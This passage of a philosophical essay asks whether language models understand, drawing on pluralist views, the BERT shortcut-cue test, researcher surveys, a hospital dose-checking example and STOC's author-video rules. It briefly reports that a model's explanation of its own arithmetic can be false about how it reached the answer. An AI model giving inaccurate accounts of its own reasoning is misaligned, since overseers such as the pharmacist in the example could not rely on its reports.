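Two chemists overhear them. One says that the children don't understand water either, because they don't know it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. The other points out that a child may know that water makes iron rust. The first answers that the child knows only that something clear and wet makes something hard and grey turn patchy and red, which is a relation between sensations. But there may be deeper levels that chemists know nothing about, and two angels watching say much the same about the chemists, while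 God, alone in the highest heaven, admires the pretty patterns.

Alexander wrote in a comment that language, sensation and chemistry are each consistent ways of knowing, and that we can map each onto the others. He doubts that anyone can say "I understand the Real Thing, whereas you're just shuffling symbols around".

This is a good reply to someone who treats one kind of contact with water as the only real kind. It doesn't show that all the denials are empty, because each observer can do things that the one below cannot. The chemist, unlike the child, can work out how much hydrogen a litre of water will yield. One reader objected to Alexander that a person could learn to add from a book that explained the method without any worked sums, but that GPT-2, the model then under discussion, could not. That objection doesn't depend on the word "understand". It is much weaker now that models can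 follow a method described in the prompt, and it could only go out of date in this way because it was a claim about the facts.

### Several kinds of understanding

Others conclude that there is more than one kind of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, say human understanding needs little data and relies on simple causal models. They ask whether language models form similar concepts. If not, enormous systems of statistical correlations might still serve the same purpose, or be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. They compare these kinds of understanding to species suited to different environments. Statistical models would do best on problems that require a lot of recorded knowledge, and people on problems where little is known but the causes are clear.

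The general idea has held up better than this division of labour. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at unpublished physics calculations in a field where the laws are clear and the answers were not on record. Melanie Mitchell still thinks AI works in nonhuman ways. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls it a form of "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to study it with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals.

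Chalmers and Trott are pluralists too. Chalmers expects most philosophical terms to have several useful concepts near them, and Trott would test for different aspects of understanding separately. The risk of pluralism is that the label "understanding" becomes too easy to apply. We could say that LOOK-UP has "tabular understanding" of falling objects, but we would learn only that it contains a table. A new kind of understanding is worth naming only if the name helps us predict what a system can do.

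Followers of Wittgenstein look instead at the practices in which people use the word. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people make a claim, others can demand reasons, and those who give none lose credibility. People can assess a language model's sentences in the same way, but the model has no standing to lose. Fenoglio holds that this would be true however capable the model became, and that no behavioural test could show otherwise. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such standing.

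Standing of this kind matters when we ask who is responsible for a false claim, but it explains less about understanding. Two chemistry students have the same standing, and their teacher can ask both for reasons, but one may understand polarity and the other may not. The difference between them must be something else, such as what they can explain and work out. Standing is therefore at most a precondition for understanding, and a defender of machines can ask why we should accept it as one.

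### When understanding is missing unnoticed

The best reason to keep the word is that understanding can be absent without anyone noticing. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model had to choose the statement that fitted an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, and the choices were "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people. Then researchers found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

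BERT is far weaker than current models, so the case is weak evidence about them. But it counts against the view that nothing depends on whether a system understands. Before the researchers changed the questions, one person might have said that BERT understood the arguments and another that it didn't, and the second would have been right about how BERT would do on the changed questions.

A deflationist can answer that we should have just predicted that BERT would fail without the clues, and not mentioned understanding. But we could have predicted this only if someone had already thought of the clues. We usually say that a person understands something because we can't list all the questions they will be able to answer. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines understanding by a system's answers to all the questions within some scope, and notes that the scope is always too large to test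 completely. It suggests that an explanation helps because it answers many questions that nobody asked. If someone says that a bent molecule is polar when its central atom pulls electrons away from the two ends, they have in effect answered the question for water and many other molecules.

This works as long as the person's other answers are consistent with the explanation. In people they usually are, which is why the one word "understand" can stand for so many abilities. But the models that defined rhyme schemes correctly and then broke them show that it's possible to have one of these abilities without another. In such cases, people who learned the word from the same examples may apply it differently without making a mistake about English.

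### Asking the researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey of language researchers. Of those surveyed, 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power, and 67 percent agreed if the model could also learn from images and other kinds of data. Only 36 percent thought that tests using text alone could measure understanding. Men agreed with the first statement more often than women (58 to 37 percent), and people in the United States more often than people in Europe (61 to 31 percent).

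The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, so we can't tell how much of the split was verbal. Agreement rose 16 points when the model could use images, which suggests that some researchers thought contact with the world mattered, which is a more specific point of disagreement than the meaning of the word. The survey predates ChatGPT and concerned what was possible in principle, so it doesn't show what researchers think of current models.

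In a newer survey, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked researchers about intelligence instead (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). They received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent of respondents called the systems of the time intelligent, and 59 percent said those systems lacked reasoning. Respondents whose goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to say such systems already existed. Their hopes may have influenced their judgment, or people impressed by the systems may have been more likely to choose that goal.

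Neither survey covers the models of late 2026, and a newer one would still measure only what researchers think. Turing called it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll.

### What depends on the answer

Chalmers suggests asking of any dispute what depends on it. With language models, one answer is whether we can predict a model's future performance from its past success. Suppose a hospital has a model check drug doses, and it gets 1,000 randomly chosen cases right. If its true error rate were 0.3 percent, the chance of this would be only about 5 percent, so its error rate for cases like these is probably lower. But the hospital learns very little from this about how the model will handle a new drug or a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. The hospital has some reason to expect correct answers in those cases if the model connects the dose with the patient's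 weight and kidney function, but a pharmacist should check the answer if the model relies on resemblance to earlier cases.

The pharmacist may also want to know whether to trust the model's explanation. The explanation may be correct about the subject but false about how the model reached its answer, like Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. Such an explanation could teach the pharmacist about the drug but wouldn't show whether the model had overlooked the patient's kidneys.

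Understanding also affects who deserves credit, which has become a practical problem for computer scientists. STOC, a leading annual conference on the theory of computing, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The organisers worry that such authors could not explain their results, answer basic questions or say what to study next. The organisers are in effect using Chalmers's method, because they can check each of these abilities without defining "understand".

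Every paper now needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which a listed author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers need not watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Each author may submit at most five papers. The two previous conferences had about 800 submissions each. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and the STOC list shows 1,665.

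A video is a weaker test than Turing's oral examination, because an author can rehearse a talk that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty has proposed a hiring process closer to an examination. They want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them, for instance in a talk at the blackboard. Fortnow adds that an AI could interview candidates about their research, though he suspects departments would feel queasy about it.

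Such an interviewer would need to recognise a good explanation of a proof, and might be able to give a better one than the candidate. It still could not be an author at STOC, which requires all authors to be human and holds them fully responsible for what they submit, including any false theorems. These rules don't establish who understands a theorem. A reviewer would have to question both the author and the model to find out.
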